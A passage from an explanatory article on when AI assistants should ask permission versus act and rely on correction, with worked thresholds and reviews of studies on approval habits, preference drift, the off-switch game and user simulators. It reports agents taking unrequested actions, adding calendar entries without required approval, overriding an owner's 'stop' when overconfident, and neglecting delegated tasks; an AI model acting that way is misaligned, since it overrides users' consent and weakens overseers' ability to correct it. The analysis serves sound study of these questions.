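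Knowing the order of a user's preferences is not enough when the assistant has to make trade-offs. Two owners may both prefer to meet at 14:00, one slightly and one strongly. If moving the meeting to 14:00 carries a 1% chance of losing a client, the move may be worth the risk only for the owner with the strong preference, and the assistant can't tell from their approvals which owner that is.

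## When should the assistant ask first, and when can it rely on correction?

When the assistant sees that moving a meeting would clear the owner's morning, it can move the meeting at once, ask first, or leave the calendar alone. It uses earlier approvals and complaints to estimate the probability $p$ that the owner would welcome the move. The best choice depends on $p$ and on how much each outcome is worth.

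### Two thresholds

Suppose a welcome move gains the owner 1 unit and an unwelcome one costs 4, because colleagues have to rearrange their day twice. A question costs 0.2 whatever the answer, and holding back is worth 0. If the owner always answers correctly, the assistant that asks will make the move only when it is welcome. The expected values are then

$$\text{act} = p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4, \qquad \text{ask} = p - 0.2, \qquad \text{hold} = 0$$

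The assistant should act when $p$ is above 95%, ask when it is between 20% and 95%, and hold back when it is below 20%. If it couldn't ask, it would act above 80%.

Suppose a welcome move gains $G$, an unwelcome one loses $L$, and a question imposes a burden $c$ on the user. The assistant should ask when its probability that the move is welcome lies between $c/G$ and $1 - c/L$, and can act without asking above that range. With $c = 0.2$, raising $L$ from 4 to 40 raises the upper threshold from 95% to 99.5%. A user should therefore expect more questions during a negotiation that one bad move could wreck than during a quiet week.

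The question is most valuable at 80%, where acting and holding back are equally good and asking beats both by 0.6. At 50%, asking beats holding back by only 0.3, even though the answer is hardest to predict there. An assistant that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would prefer to ask at 50%, where it would learn more about the owner but improve its decision less.

### Owners who approve out of habit

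These thresholds assume that the owner reads the question. Suppose instead that the owner approves every welcome proposal and also half of the unwelcome ones, out of habit. Asking is now worth

$$p - 4 \times 0.5\,(1-p) - 0.2 = 3p - 2.2$$

so it beats holding back only above 73%, and acting beats it above 90%. The range in which asking pays has shrunk from 75 percentage points to about 17. The higher the rate of habitual approval, the narrower the range, and it disappears when the owner approves three quarters of unwelcome proposals. Beyond that point, a question costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and the assistant should act above 80% and otherwise hold back.

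An assistant with a careless owner should act without asking at 90%, while one with a careful owner should wait for 95%. The careless owner's answer would stop only half of the bad moves, so the assistant gives up less by not asking. At the lower end, the assistant with the careless owner should hold back more often, because its owner is less likely to catch its mistakes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on how often people approve things they didn't ask for. In the study, 113 people in the United States with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the scripted tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a \$25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action.

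That group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unrequested ones, or about 73% of all prompts. They were therefore only 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action as an unrequested one. Approval of the unrequested actions varied widely. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Some people may have welcomed the call to the airport even though they hadn't requested it. If people approve welcome actions more readily than unwelcome ones, the 40% is more likely to overstate habitual approval than to understate it. If we take the 40% at face value, asking would be worthwhile between about 69% and 92% in the calendar example. The participants also had nothing to lose, and might have read the prompts more carefully if the bank account had been their own.

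A second study, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), separates habit from misunderstanding a little better. It had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by choosing which data it needed for a task and then deciding whether it could share each item. People agreed to share an unnecessary item about 78% of the time when they thought it was needed, and 38% of the time when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary. A clearer question might prevent the first kind of mistake, but it would help less with the second, because these people already knew that the task didn't require the data.

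In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents, then surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. They also recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, a calendar assistant whose user refuses a 14:00 slot can't tell whether to propose 16:00 or drop the idea.

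### When the owner can undo the move

If the owner can easily put the meeting back, a mistake costs less, and the assistant has less reason to ask. Suppose a correction limits the loss from an unwelcome move to 0.5, while an uncorrected one still costs 4. If the owner corrects unwelcome moves with probability $r$, the expected loss from one is

$$0.5r + 4(1-r)$$

If the owner corrects every mistake, the expected loss from a mistake falls to 0.5, and the assistant should act without asking whenever it is more than 60% confident. If the owner corrects only half of them ($r = 0.5$), the threshold rises to 91%. At $r = 0.1$ it is 94.5%, close to the 95% that applies when correction is impossible. So an undo button does little to justify acting without asking unless the owner notices mistakes and uses it.

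The REVOIR system, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applies this reasoning to requests in ordinary language. It generates several possible meanings of the request, then uses a language model to simulate how the user would answer a question under each one. For each simulated answer, it updates the probability of each meaning and estimates how good its best action would then be. The average improvement is the question's *value of information*. If the user can reply after the assistant acts, REVOIR simulates the user's corrections in the same way. It asks only if asking has a higher estimated value than acting, after subtracting a penalty for the messages the user would have to read and write.

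REVOIR's designers tested it on 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a language model playing the user. In one version, the assistant's answer ended the conversation. With GPT-5.4-mini, two methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as good as REVOIR's, one of them slightly better, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In the other, the user could correct the answer. In a comparison using a smaller model, REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method needed more.

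Longer reasoning did not have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to work out whether a question would help.

In a second test, assistants did cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, close to the result of an assistant that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59%, about six points more than the assistant that always asked and well above the 44% of a model specially trained to ask questions. The six-point lead appeared only with those examples, so it seems to come from knowing about other users, while the reduction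 in questions seems to come from choosing when to ask.

REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss two questions that would be useful together but not alone. In the cooking test, it asked all its questions before it started to plan, so it couldn't ask about a problem it discovered halfway through. Its designers haven't yet tested it on real users, whose corrections are less dependable than a simulated user's.

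### What happens when preferences change

So far, the owner's preference has stayed the same. If it changes, an assistant that was right to stop asking can keep making the same mistake. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* using PAHF, a framework developed at Meta that learns from the user's answers before an action and corrections after it.

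A PAHF agent keeps short written notes about each user, such as "favourite drink is Coke". When it gets a request, it looks for relevant notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks a question and stores the answer before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the closest note or adds a new one.

Liang and colleagues analysed an idealised version of this agent over $T$ tasks, during which the user's preferences change at most $K$ times. A fraction $\gamma$ of the tasks are ambiguous, which they define as the agent having at least some fixed chance of error even if it makes the best possible use of what it knows.

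Their first proposition concerns changes in preference when no task seems ambiguous. Without corrections, the expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of tasks, $T$. In the proof, a user switches from one option to the other at a random time. The agent sees nothing that depends on when the switch happens, so it can do no better than guess, and it makes about $T/4$ errors on average, or 25 in 100 tasks. An agent that gets a correction after its first error, and learns the right action from it, makes at most one error per change.

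The second proposition covers ambiguous tasks when preferences don't change. An agent that never asks makes errors in proportion to $\gamma T$. If it can ask $k$ questions per ambiguous task, each with $m$ possible answers that split the remaining possibilities evenly, the chance of error on that task falls to at most $m^{-k}$.

Putting the two together gives the paper's *regret bound*. Regret here is the number of errors the agent makes beyond those of an agent that always knows the user's current preferences, which makes none:

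$$\text{expected regret} = O(K + \gamma T m^{-k})$$

The $O$ means that the bound holds up to a constant factor, which is 1 in this proof. If 300 of 1,000 tasks are ambiguous, the user's preferences change five times, and the agent asks two four-way questions per ambiguous task, it makes at most $5 + 300/16$, or about 24, errors. Without any questions or corrections, it could make hundreds.

The bound covers errors but not questions. Liang and colleagues point out that letting $k$ grow with the logarithm of $T$ shrinks the second term to $\gamma$, so almost all remaining errors come from changes in preference. With 1,000 tasks and four-way questions, that means asking five questions per ambiguous task. Asking five instead of two would avoid about 18 errors but add 900 questions. With the values from the calendar example, where an error instead of a welcome move loses 5 units in all, avoiding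 those errors would save about 92 units, but the extra questions would lose 180.

### Why the agent stopped asking

Liang and colleagues tested the framework in two settings with simulated users. Language models played the users, except that a fixed rule gave the feedback on purchases. In the first setting, a household and office robot served 40 users, each with 30 tasks per phase. One user, Alex, usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. In the second, an agent shopped for 20 users, each with 45 tasks per phase. For each task, it had to choose one of three products or buy nothing. The wrong products often had several features the user liked and one the user wouldn't accept. The agent could ask at most one question per ambiguous task.

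The experiment had four phases. The agent first learned each user's preferences from scratch, then took a test with no feedback, using only its notes. In the third phase, the researchers changed the preferences and repeated the original training tasks, which now had different right answers. For example, Alex now wanted an energy drink when drowsy. The fourth phase was another test without feedback. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right in the two tests.

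| Agent | Robot, before the change | Robot, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's discussion quotes 67.9% and 70.5% as the robot results after the change, but its own table gives them as the results before it.)

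In the robot setting, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than an agent with no memory, which had no outdated notes to rely on. The question-asking agent asked when it found no relevant note, and by the end of the first phase it had notes on most things. After the change, the old notes still looked like clear answers, so it rarely asked and went on serving herbal tea.

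The shopping results are less clear. The questions-only agent and both agents that received corrections scored much higher after the shoppers' preferences changed than before. The researchers had reversed the robot users' preferences but reshuffled the shoppers' at random, so some of the old shopping notes would still have been right. That may explain why the change did less damage, but not why the scores rose so much. The evidence that questions alone leave an agent stuck with old preferences therefore comes mainly from the robot experiment, though in both settings the questions-only agent ended with much lower scores than the agents that received corrections.

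Adding questions to corrections made only a small difference in these tests. The gap was two to four percentage points in three of the columns and half a point, within the margin of error, in the robot test after the change. But the tests measured what the agents had learned by the end of training, and asking helps mainly earlier. Agents that could ask made fewer errors on their first encounters with a user, before there was anything to correct.

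The questions-only agent fails partly because it doesn't doubt its own notes, and corrections aren't the only remedy. The proof of the first proposition assumes that an agent never asks about a task that seems unambiguous. But an agent that knew a change was coming at some random time would be only 50% sure, halfway through, that the old preference still applied. The task would then be ambiguous by the paper's definition, and the agent could ask.

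A calendar assistant could allow for this by lowering its confidence over time. Suppose it is 99% sure after the owner's last answer that the move is welcome, and each week there is a 2% chance that the owner stops welcoming it. Its confidence after $n$ weeks is $0.99 \times 0.98^n$, which is 95.1% after two weeks and 93.2% after three. With the earlier threshold of 95%, it should check with the owner in the third week, even if it has made no mistakes. The right interval depends on how often preferences actually change.

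### Deferring to someone who can say stop

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a more general form of this problem. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. The paper proves that if the human always makes the right decision, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm the human.

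With the calendar payoffs and no penalty for waiting, an assistant that is 80% sure gains 0.8 by letting the owner decide. At 99% it gains only 0.04, and at 100% it gains nothing. So an assistant that is uncertain about what the owner wants has a reason to defer even without a separate instruction to obey, but it loses that reason once it is certain.

The argument becomes weaker when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner stops 10% of welcome moves and lets through 10% of unwelcome ones, an assistant that is more than about 97% sure will expect to do better by ignoring the owner. That is the right choice if its 97% is accurate. But an assistant with old notes can be 97% sure and wrong, and then it overrides the owner when the objection would have helped. If an assistant defers because it is uncertain, its safety depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty, so a designer may prefer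 to let the owner's "stop" take effect regardless of what the assistant believes.

### Complaints that don't say what the owner wants

PAHF's guarantee of one error per change depends on each correction containing enough information to identify the right action. "Actually, I like Sprite most now" contains enough, but "Why is the budget meeting at two?" does not.

Suppose the owner's preference switches to another of $n$ possible slots, and the owner complains about every wrong slot without naming the right one. The assistant makes its first error with the old slot and then has to try the others. It makes at most $n-1$ errors before reaching the right slot, and $n/2$ on average if all the other slots are equally likely. With four slots, that is up to three errors per change and two on average.

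If the owner complains about a wrong slot only with probability $r$, the assistant makes an average of $1/r$ errors up to and including the first one that draws a complaint. This repeats for each wrong slot it tries, so the worst case is $(n-1)/r$ errors on average. With four slots and $r = 0.1$, this is 30 errors for a single change in preference, where PAHF's analysis allows one. Even then, the assistant could not be sure that it had reached the right slot, because the owner's silence would still be weak evidence.

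Uninformative complaints seem to be common. In the LiveAsset study, most messages that pointed out a problem did not say what the result should be. PAHF's simulated users were more helpful. After a wrong purchase, for example, they named the feature that made the product unacceptable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be inconsistent or mistaken, and that their framework doesn't explicitly handle this.

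The simplest remedy is to follow a complaint with a question, such as "Sorry, what time would suit you?" The complaint shows that the old note is wrong, which the assistant would not have thought to ask about, and the user's answer shows what should replace it. PAHF's analysis assumes that a correction alone provides both pieces of information. Asking the question brings the number of errors back down to about $1/r$ per change, or ten when $r = 0.1$. The assistant can reduce errors further only by making its actions easier to notice or by checking from time to time without waiting for a complaint.

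### Questions that pay for themselves later

A question may also be worth asking because the assistant can reuse the answer, even if the benefit to the current task alone wouldn't justify it. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seat preference. Asking about it carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers one booking at a time never asks, because asking would mean a net loss of 0.10. Over four bookings, the answer would have been worth 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

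If asking causes a one-off loss of $c$ and each use of the answer gains $g$, asking is worthwhile when the assistant expects to use the answer more than $c/g$ times, which is three times in this example. Reusing an answer also widens the range in which asking is worthwhile in the calendar example. If one answer settled ten similar moves, the loss from asking would fall from 0.2 to 0.02 per move, and the range would run from 2% to 99.5%.

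Wang and colleagues built a simulated benchmark with 16 kinds of task, where the assistant could ask about a user's hidden preferences but incurred a penalty for asking. Over 20 tasks, 34% of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the assistant could reuse the answers. A method that judged each question by its value to the current task learned 5% of these preferences. The researchers' method, which estimates how often future tasks will use the answer, learned 80%. Asking about everything was worse than never asking, because most answers didn't help enough to make up for the penalty.

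An answer can be reused only while the preference lasts. If a user's seat preference changed after two flights, asking about it would gain 0.10 but carry a penalty of 0.15. Wang and colleagues treat an answer as valid for every later task, so an assistant whose user has less settled habits should expect to reuse each answer fewer times and should ask about those habits less.

### Rules and predictions in place of questions

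An owner could save the assistant many questions by setting rules in advance. Before the simulated day began in Yan's study, one group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. For a third group of 44, a language model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to them, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.

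People who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimated that people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer than those who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. The gap of about 14 points between the rule-setters and those with the automatic reviewer was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

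The main reason is that the rules left most decisions to the participants. The 35 people set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask". Under these rules, participants reviewed 199 unrequested actions and approved 133. "Allow" rules let through only 15 unrequested actions. People in this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything.

Selection explains some of that difference, because anyone who chose "never" for private data didn't see the prompts about it. But it can't explain all of it, since a larger share of unrequested actions went ahead in this group even counting those the rules blocked. Perhaps setting rules made people less vigilant afterwards, though the study wasn't designed to isolate a cause. Yan also added people to the rules group after the random assignment, to bring the numbers closer together.

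The rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person. Including the time it took to set the rules, the total saving was about 13 seconds and could easily have been zero. Over months of use, the saving would grow but the setup time wouldn't. For the calendar's owner, a rule such as "never move a meeting with my boss" could be worth setting, whereas "ask me about meetings" would leave the assistant with the original problem.

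Another approach is to predict the owner's answer. Wu and colleagues gave participants four choices for each item of data: always share it, share it this time, refuse this time, or never share it. They tried to predict the "always" and "never" decisions from each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. Their system combined a language model that read the person's history with a method that online shops use to recommend products.

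It predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered just 26% of the requests. It wrongly predicted permission for 15% of the requests that people had refused.

People's earlier decisions were far more useful to the researchers' system than what they said about themselves. About 69% of the decisions in the data were "always share", so a system that shared everything would have been right that often. The researchers' system was right only 66.9% of the time when it relied on facts such as a person's age and attitudes to privacy, and 77.7% of the time when it also had the person's decisions from one to four earlier requests.

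The prediction test was also easier than real use would be. The researchers left out decisions that applied only to the current request, which made up more than half of the participants' decisions. A deployed assistant would also face these cases, where people weren't ready to commit. Among the decisions that were included, people had granted 92.8% of the requests that the system predicted they would grant. That is below the 95% required to act without asking in the calendar example, so the assistant there should still ask about a typical request of this kind.

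How well an assistant can predict a user's choices depends on the subject. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% did. One participant readily shared data about health and travel but refused for finance and shopping, and the system predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time. An assistant that had learned from a few requests about music would have been wrong to assume that its user was equally willing to share bank account data.

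Even perfect predictions would only reproduce the answers people give. Participants often agreed to share data that the task didn't need, so an assistant that accurately predicted their decisions would share it too. Not asking saves the owner from clicking yes, but it also removes a prompt that might occasionally have made them stop and think.

### Judging a proposal and doing the work

An assistant built on a language model may not follow any of these rules unless its designers impose them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. In 48 pairs of scenarios, the two versions differed in one main respect, such as whether a file would go to the Trash or be permanently deleted.

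Three computer-science students also labelled the scenarios, and the models agreed with the students' majority decision between 51% and 73% of the time. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule to show that a system can often agree with people while ignoring the differences that should matter. The rule looked for risky words and a few phrases about missing information. It agreed with the majority 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs.

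The models did respond to some of those differences. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made little difference. Removing the user's request for the action had the largest effect, lowering every model's rate of acting by at least 78 points. The students' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, so the models were stricter than the students about unrequested actions. Yan's automatic reviewer was similarly strict, referring every unrequested action to participants, who approved nearly half of them.

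But these were judgments about an action the model had been shown. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out, with simulated tools and the option of asking the user a question. Every model asked less often in the tasks than in its judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%.

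The cause isn't clear because the two settings differ in several ways. When carrying out a task, the model had to work out its own action, and the instructions didn't mention permission. The models may have considered whether they needed approval only when the format prompted them to. Whatever the cause, a model can look more cautious when judging proposals in a test than it will be when it has access to the owner's calendar.

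When the models did ask, a yes didn't always answer the question. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to 227 questions. Of these, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the model then acted in 117 cases. In the others, the models offered alternatives, asked about timing or mixed a request for permission with a request for information. After a yes to a question about timing, they acted only a third of the time. If the assistant asks "Shall I move the budget meeting to 14:00, or would 16:00 be better?", a yes shows that some move is acceptable but not which one.

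The models did much better with explicit rules. Pochampally gave three of them written policies that determined when to act and when to ask, and all three, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the right decision at least 97% of the time. This suggests that a designer should calculate the thresholds outside the model and give it the resulting rule, for example "ask before moving any meeting with more than five people". The owner's approvals and complaints can then adjust the rule. The model would still need to recognise when a rule applies, which was fairly clear in the tests with written policies.

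## How well does a simulated user stand in for a real one?

In many of the tests so far, a program or a language model played the user. Researchers use these *user simulators* because they can't look up what a real user wants, so they can't measure how close an assistant's estimate came. With a simulated user, they choose the preference, hide it from the assistant, and compare it with the assistant's estimate at the end.

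Simulators also save time. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in Proactivity-Gym, which simulates an agent helping one person for 7 to 10 days. One real person would have needed more than 40 years to live through all 2,070 runs one after another. Each agent also starts with the same user in the same circumstances, whereas a real user who has just watched one assistant move a budget meeting will judge the next one differently.

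The test directly measures only how well the assistant does with the simulated user the researcher built. How much the result reveals about real users depends on the design.

### Sampling answers from a formula

The simplest simulator generates answers from the Bernoulli approval model. The researcher picks an owner's weights and line. When the assistant proposes moving the budget meeting, the program calculates the probability of a yes, which was 0.69 for the owner in the earlier example, and answers yes with that probability. If the assistant acts without asking and the margin is negative, the program complains with a reporting probability set by the researcher.

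After 50 answers, the researcher can compare the assistant's estimated weights with the simulated owner's true weights and check whether the assistant is *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives an 80% chance of a yes, the owner says yes 80% of the time. The researcher can also easily double the noise or halve the reporting probability, keep everything else the same, and simulate another thousand owners.

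This design leaves out anything the researcher didn't put into the formula, such as an owner refusing because they have already been asked two questions that morning. Oh and colleagues also questioned 30 people, who would accept correct work only 26.7% of the time if it competed with what they were doing, for example by using up a shared computing allowance. They would accept work done overnight 97.8% of the time, even if they had to correct it in the morning. A formula based only on the quality of the work would have predicted the opposite.

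### A language model in the role of the user

A language model simulating a user can react to things nobody listed in advance. The researcher writes a goal or a description of the user. At each turn, the model receives this text and whatever the user would be able to see, then writes a reply or chooses an action.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE; Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person using a phone. The model playing the user has a goal, such as scheduling a meeting that an email mentions. It has to open apps and move from screen to screen as a person would, and it sees only shortened notifications. The assistant can read the full messages and use any app directly, but it needs the user's approval before it changes anything. The user can accept a proposal, reject it or carry on with something else.

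GPT-5-mini played the user in 143 scenarios, with instructions to be strict. It accepted 78.2% of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 17.6% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Acceptance rates for the other five assistants were between 58.4% and 71.2%.

Gemma's acceptance rate was low mainly because the user ignored 74.7% of its proposals and went to find out more, for instance by opening an email after seeing only its first line. The user rejected only 6.4% outright. An assistant that counted the ignored proposals as refusals would infer dislike where the user mostly lacked information. Most of these cases never reached a decision because the simulation stopped after ten turns. The acceptance rate therefore depends partly on a limit that a real phone wouldn't have.

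The weakness of this design is that a written description doesn't determine the user's answers. For example, "Prefers clear mornings" doesn't specify how many colleagues the user would disturb for a free hour, so the answer depends on which model plays the user. Nathani and colleagues measured this effect by changing that model. The table gives the share of proposals accepted over 50 scenarios, each run four times.

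| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 49.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 34.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0% | 32.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 61.6% | 23.9% | 76.4% |

In the approval model, the log-odds of a yes are the owner's margin divided by the noise. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude lowers the log-odds by between 1.4 and 1.6 for all four assistants, so Claude behaves much like the same user with a stricter standard for approval. Replacing GPT-5-mini with Qwen barely changes the log-odds for the best assistant and raises them by 0.7 for the worst, as a user who read the proposals less carefully might. This interpretation is rough because each approval rate averages over many different proposals, and the assistants also adapt to what the user does.

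Nathani and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the assistants holds when the simulated user changes. Claude does have the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, but the ranking by completed tasks is less stable. Gemini 3 Flash came third with GPT-5-mini as the user (35.0%) and first with Qwen (44.5%). Nathani and colleagues prefer GPT-5-mini as the standard user because its results are spread widely enough to tell good assistants from bad ones. That spread is useful for comparing assistants, but it isn't evidence that real people would accept 80% of Claude's proposals rather than 50%.

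### Rules for the decision, a language model for the wording

Proactivity-Gym does not leave the decision to the language model. One scenario has three versions of a user called Jordan, who wants a monitor and cable for £160. With the Reviewer, the agent must get approval for everything except reading records and keeping private notes. The Planner lets the agent save a purchase plan without approval, but not buy anything. The Operator also lets it buy the monitor and cable. All three require approval for any refund claim.

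When the agent asks for permission, it sends a message and a list of the actions it wants to take. A *state machine*, a program that applies fixed rules, then approves, declines or postpones the request. Its decision depends on the listed actions, the simulated time, the persona, earlier decisions and the current level of trust. A language model, Qwen 3.8-27B, words this decision in the user's style. Before the agent acts, the environment checks the recorded decision and ignores the wording, so a reply that sounds too generous can't give the agent extra permission.

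This keeps the conversation fairly natural while giving every task a known right answer. But the simulated user can approve only actions the designers thought of. The state machine rejects any others, including better ideas that might delight a real Jordan. The rules for each persona are still the researchers' own, however natural the replies sound.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) separates the information given to the agent from the information used to evaluate it. The agent receives the user's current wishes, stored memories, permissions and available evidence. A separate record contains the answer key and the conditions that count as violations, and the evaluator uses it only after the agent has chosen an action.

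Fixed rules are a reasonable way to simulate a user's permissions, but a poorer way to simulate a user's judgment about whether somebody talked the agent into a bad deal, because people agree less about that. In a version with 120 scenarios, three people independently checked 240 of the agents' actions. Any two of them agreed 96% of the time on whether an action went beyond the user's consent, and 92% of the time on whether it leaked private information. They agreed less on whether the agent had given in to manipulation by a platform.

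### Good work, wrong level of initiative

Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of nine language models and three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. Each combination went through ten scenarios with three personas, three times each. One score, from 0 to 100, measured the quality of the work, including whether the agent spotted needs the user hadn't mentioned. Another measured how often the agent went as far as the user wanted, whether that meant preparing something privately, suggesting it, or carrying it out.

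Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 for work quality, but it went as far as the user wanted in only 52.4% of tasks. The other models did so in 39% to 51%. More reasoning improved the quality of the work but barely improved how well models matched the user's wishes. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol to its highest reasoning setting increased its quality score from 50.0 to 58.9, but its match with the user's wishes rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%. The models had even more trouble with timing. When two tasks competed, Opus 5 dealt with the urgent one and explicitly postponed the other in 51.7% of runs, while every other model averaged below 20%.

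Much of the mismatch came from agents doing too little. When the user had delegated a task, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases; the figure for Opus 5 was 46%.

Two language models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, also rated how far the user would trust each agent. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, even though it misjudged the user's wishes almost half the time. Across all runs, their trust ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work but only 0.23 with how well the agent matched the user's wishes. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.89, but both models could be overlooking the same things. Qwen also worded the simulated user's replies, which could have skewed its ratings, but Gemini's similar ratings suggest that this didn't cause the pattern.

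The 30 participants in the human study, mostly students, reacted more strongly. They read accounts of a simulated week and imagined being the user. In one, the user of a language-learning app insists on approving every review session before the agent adds it to the calendar. The agent asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and reports this afterwards. The session itself is fine, as is all the agents' work in these accounts. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale on days 2, 4 and 7.

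Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent switched from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when it switched back. In the week when the agent respected the user's wishes, then ignored them, then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness. A simulator that raised and lowered trust by equal steps would have returned it to 4.43, making an assistant's mistakes look easier to repair than they are.

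These figures come from readers with nothing at stake. The questionnaire also reminded them of their previous rating and asked whether the agent had been right to ask first or go ahead, which may have drawn attention to the change. The figures also don't prove that the language-model judges were wrong. The judges rated runs in which the quality of the work varied a lot, while the participants read accounts in which the work was always correct, so they had little besides permission to react to. Giving both groups the same accounts would make the comparison fairer.

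Participants also seemed to mind an unnecessary question less than a skipped approval. They chose between an agent that did incomplete work in the way the user wanted and one that did complete work in the wrong way. They picked the incomplete but obedient agent 68.3% of the time when the user had asked to approve things first, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated the task. In the delegated case, then, most accepted an unnecessary question to get better work. Since unnecessary caution was common among the tested agents, the 52.4% probably makes Opus 5 look worse than its users would find it, and some of the judges' leniency may be justified. However, one participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after the user had told it not to.

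### Checking a simulator against five people

A more direct test is to put a simulator in a real person's place and see whether it complains when the person did. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that turns users' corrections of coding agents into lasting rules. The simulated user is a language model with a written profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. It interprets what the agent did, identifies which preferences apply, decides whether to correct the agent, then checks for anything it overlooked.

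They tested this procedure on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. In 357 of these the researcher had corrected the agent, and in the other 433, chosen to match, the researcher hadn't. The results are averages over the five people:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of real corrections where the simulator also made one (recall) | 0.953 |
| Share of simulated corrections where the person had also made one (precision) | 0.864 |
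| Share of uncorrected moments where the simulator stayed silent (specificity) | 0.940 |
| Share of real corrections where it identified the preference behind them | 0.668 |

The simulator is good at predicting when a person would complain, but clearly worse at predicting what the complaint would be about. In about a third of cases, it missed the preference behind the person's correction, so an assistant could learn the wrong lesson from a well-timed complaint. This would affect an assistant that only counts complaints less than one that turns each complaint into a rule.

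The precision also depends on how common corrections are. They made up 45% of the sample, but real users may complain far less often. Suppose a calendar owner complains at 50 of 1,000 moments. With the recall and specificity in the table, the simulator would complain at about 48 of those 50, but also at 57 of the other 950. That is roughly twice as many complaints as the owner made, and more than half would come when the owner had said nothing. The assistant would then appear to learn faster than it could from the real person. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the matched moments may have been harder to judge than ordinary ones.

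Even a perfect score would show only that the simulator speaks up when people do. The researchers may have been silently annoyed at some of the 433 moments they didn't correct, but the test counts the simulator's silence there as correct. The test therefore can't separate the preference from the reporting probability.

Other comparisons with real people have gone less well. In UXBench, even the most accurate language model missed more than a third of the replies that real users had disliked. Zhou and colleagues' simulator had an easier task, because it worked from a profile of the person's preferences and looked for corrections in the person's own history. In the Pac-Man experiments, people taught a program better than a simulated expert did, probably because the expert was too strict. A simulator can be stricter or more forgiving than real people, and the only way to find out is to compare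 them.

### When the simulator and the assistant share an assumption

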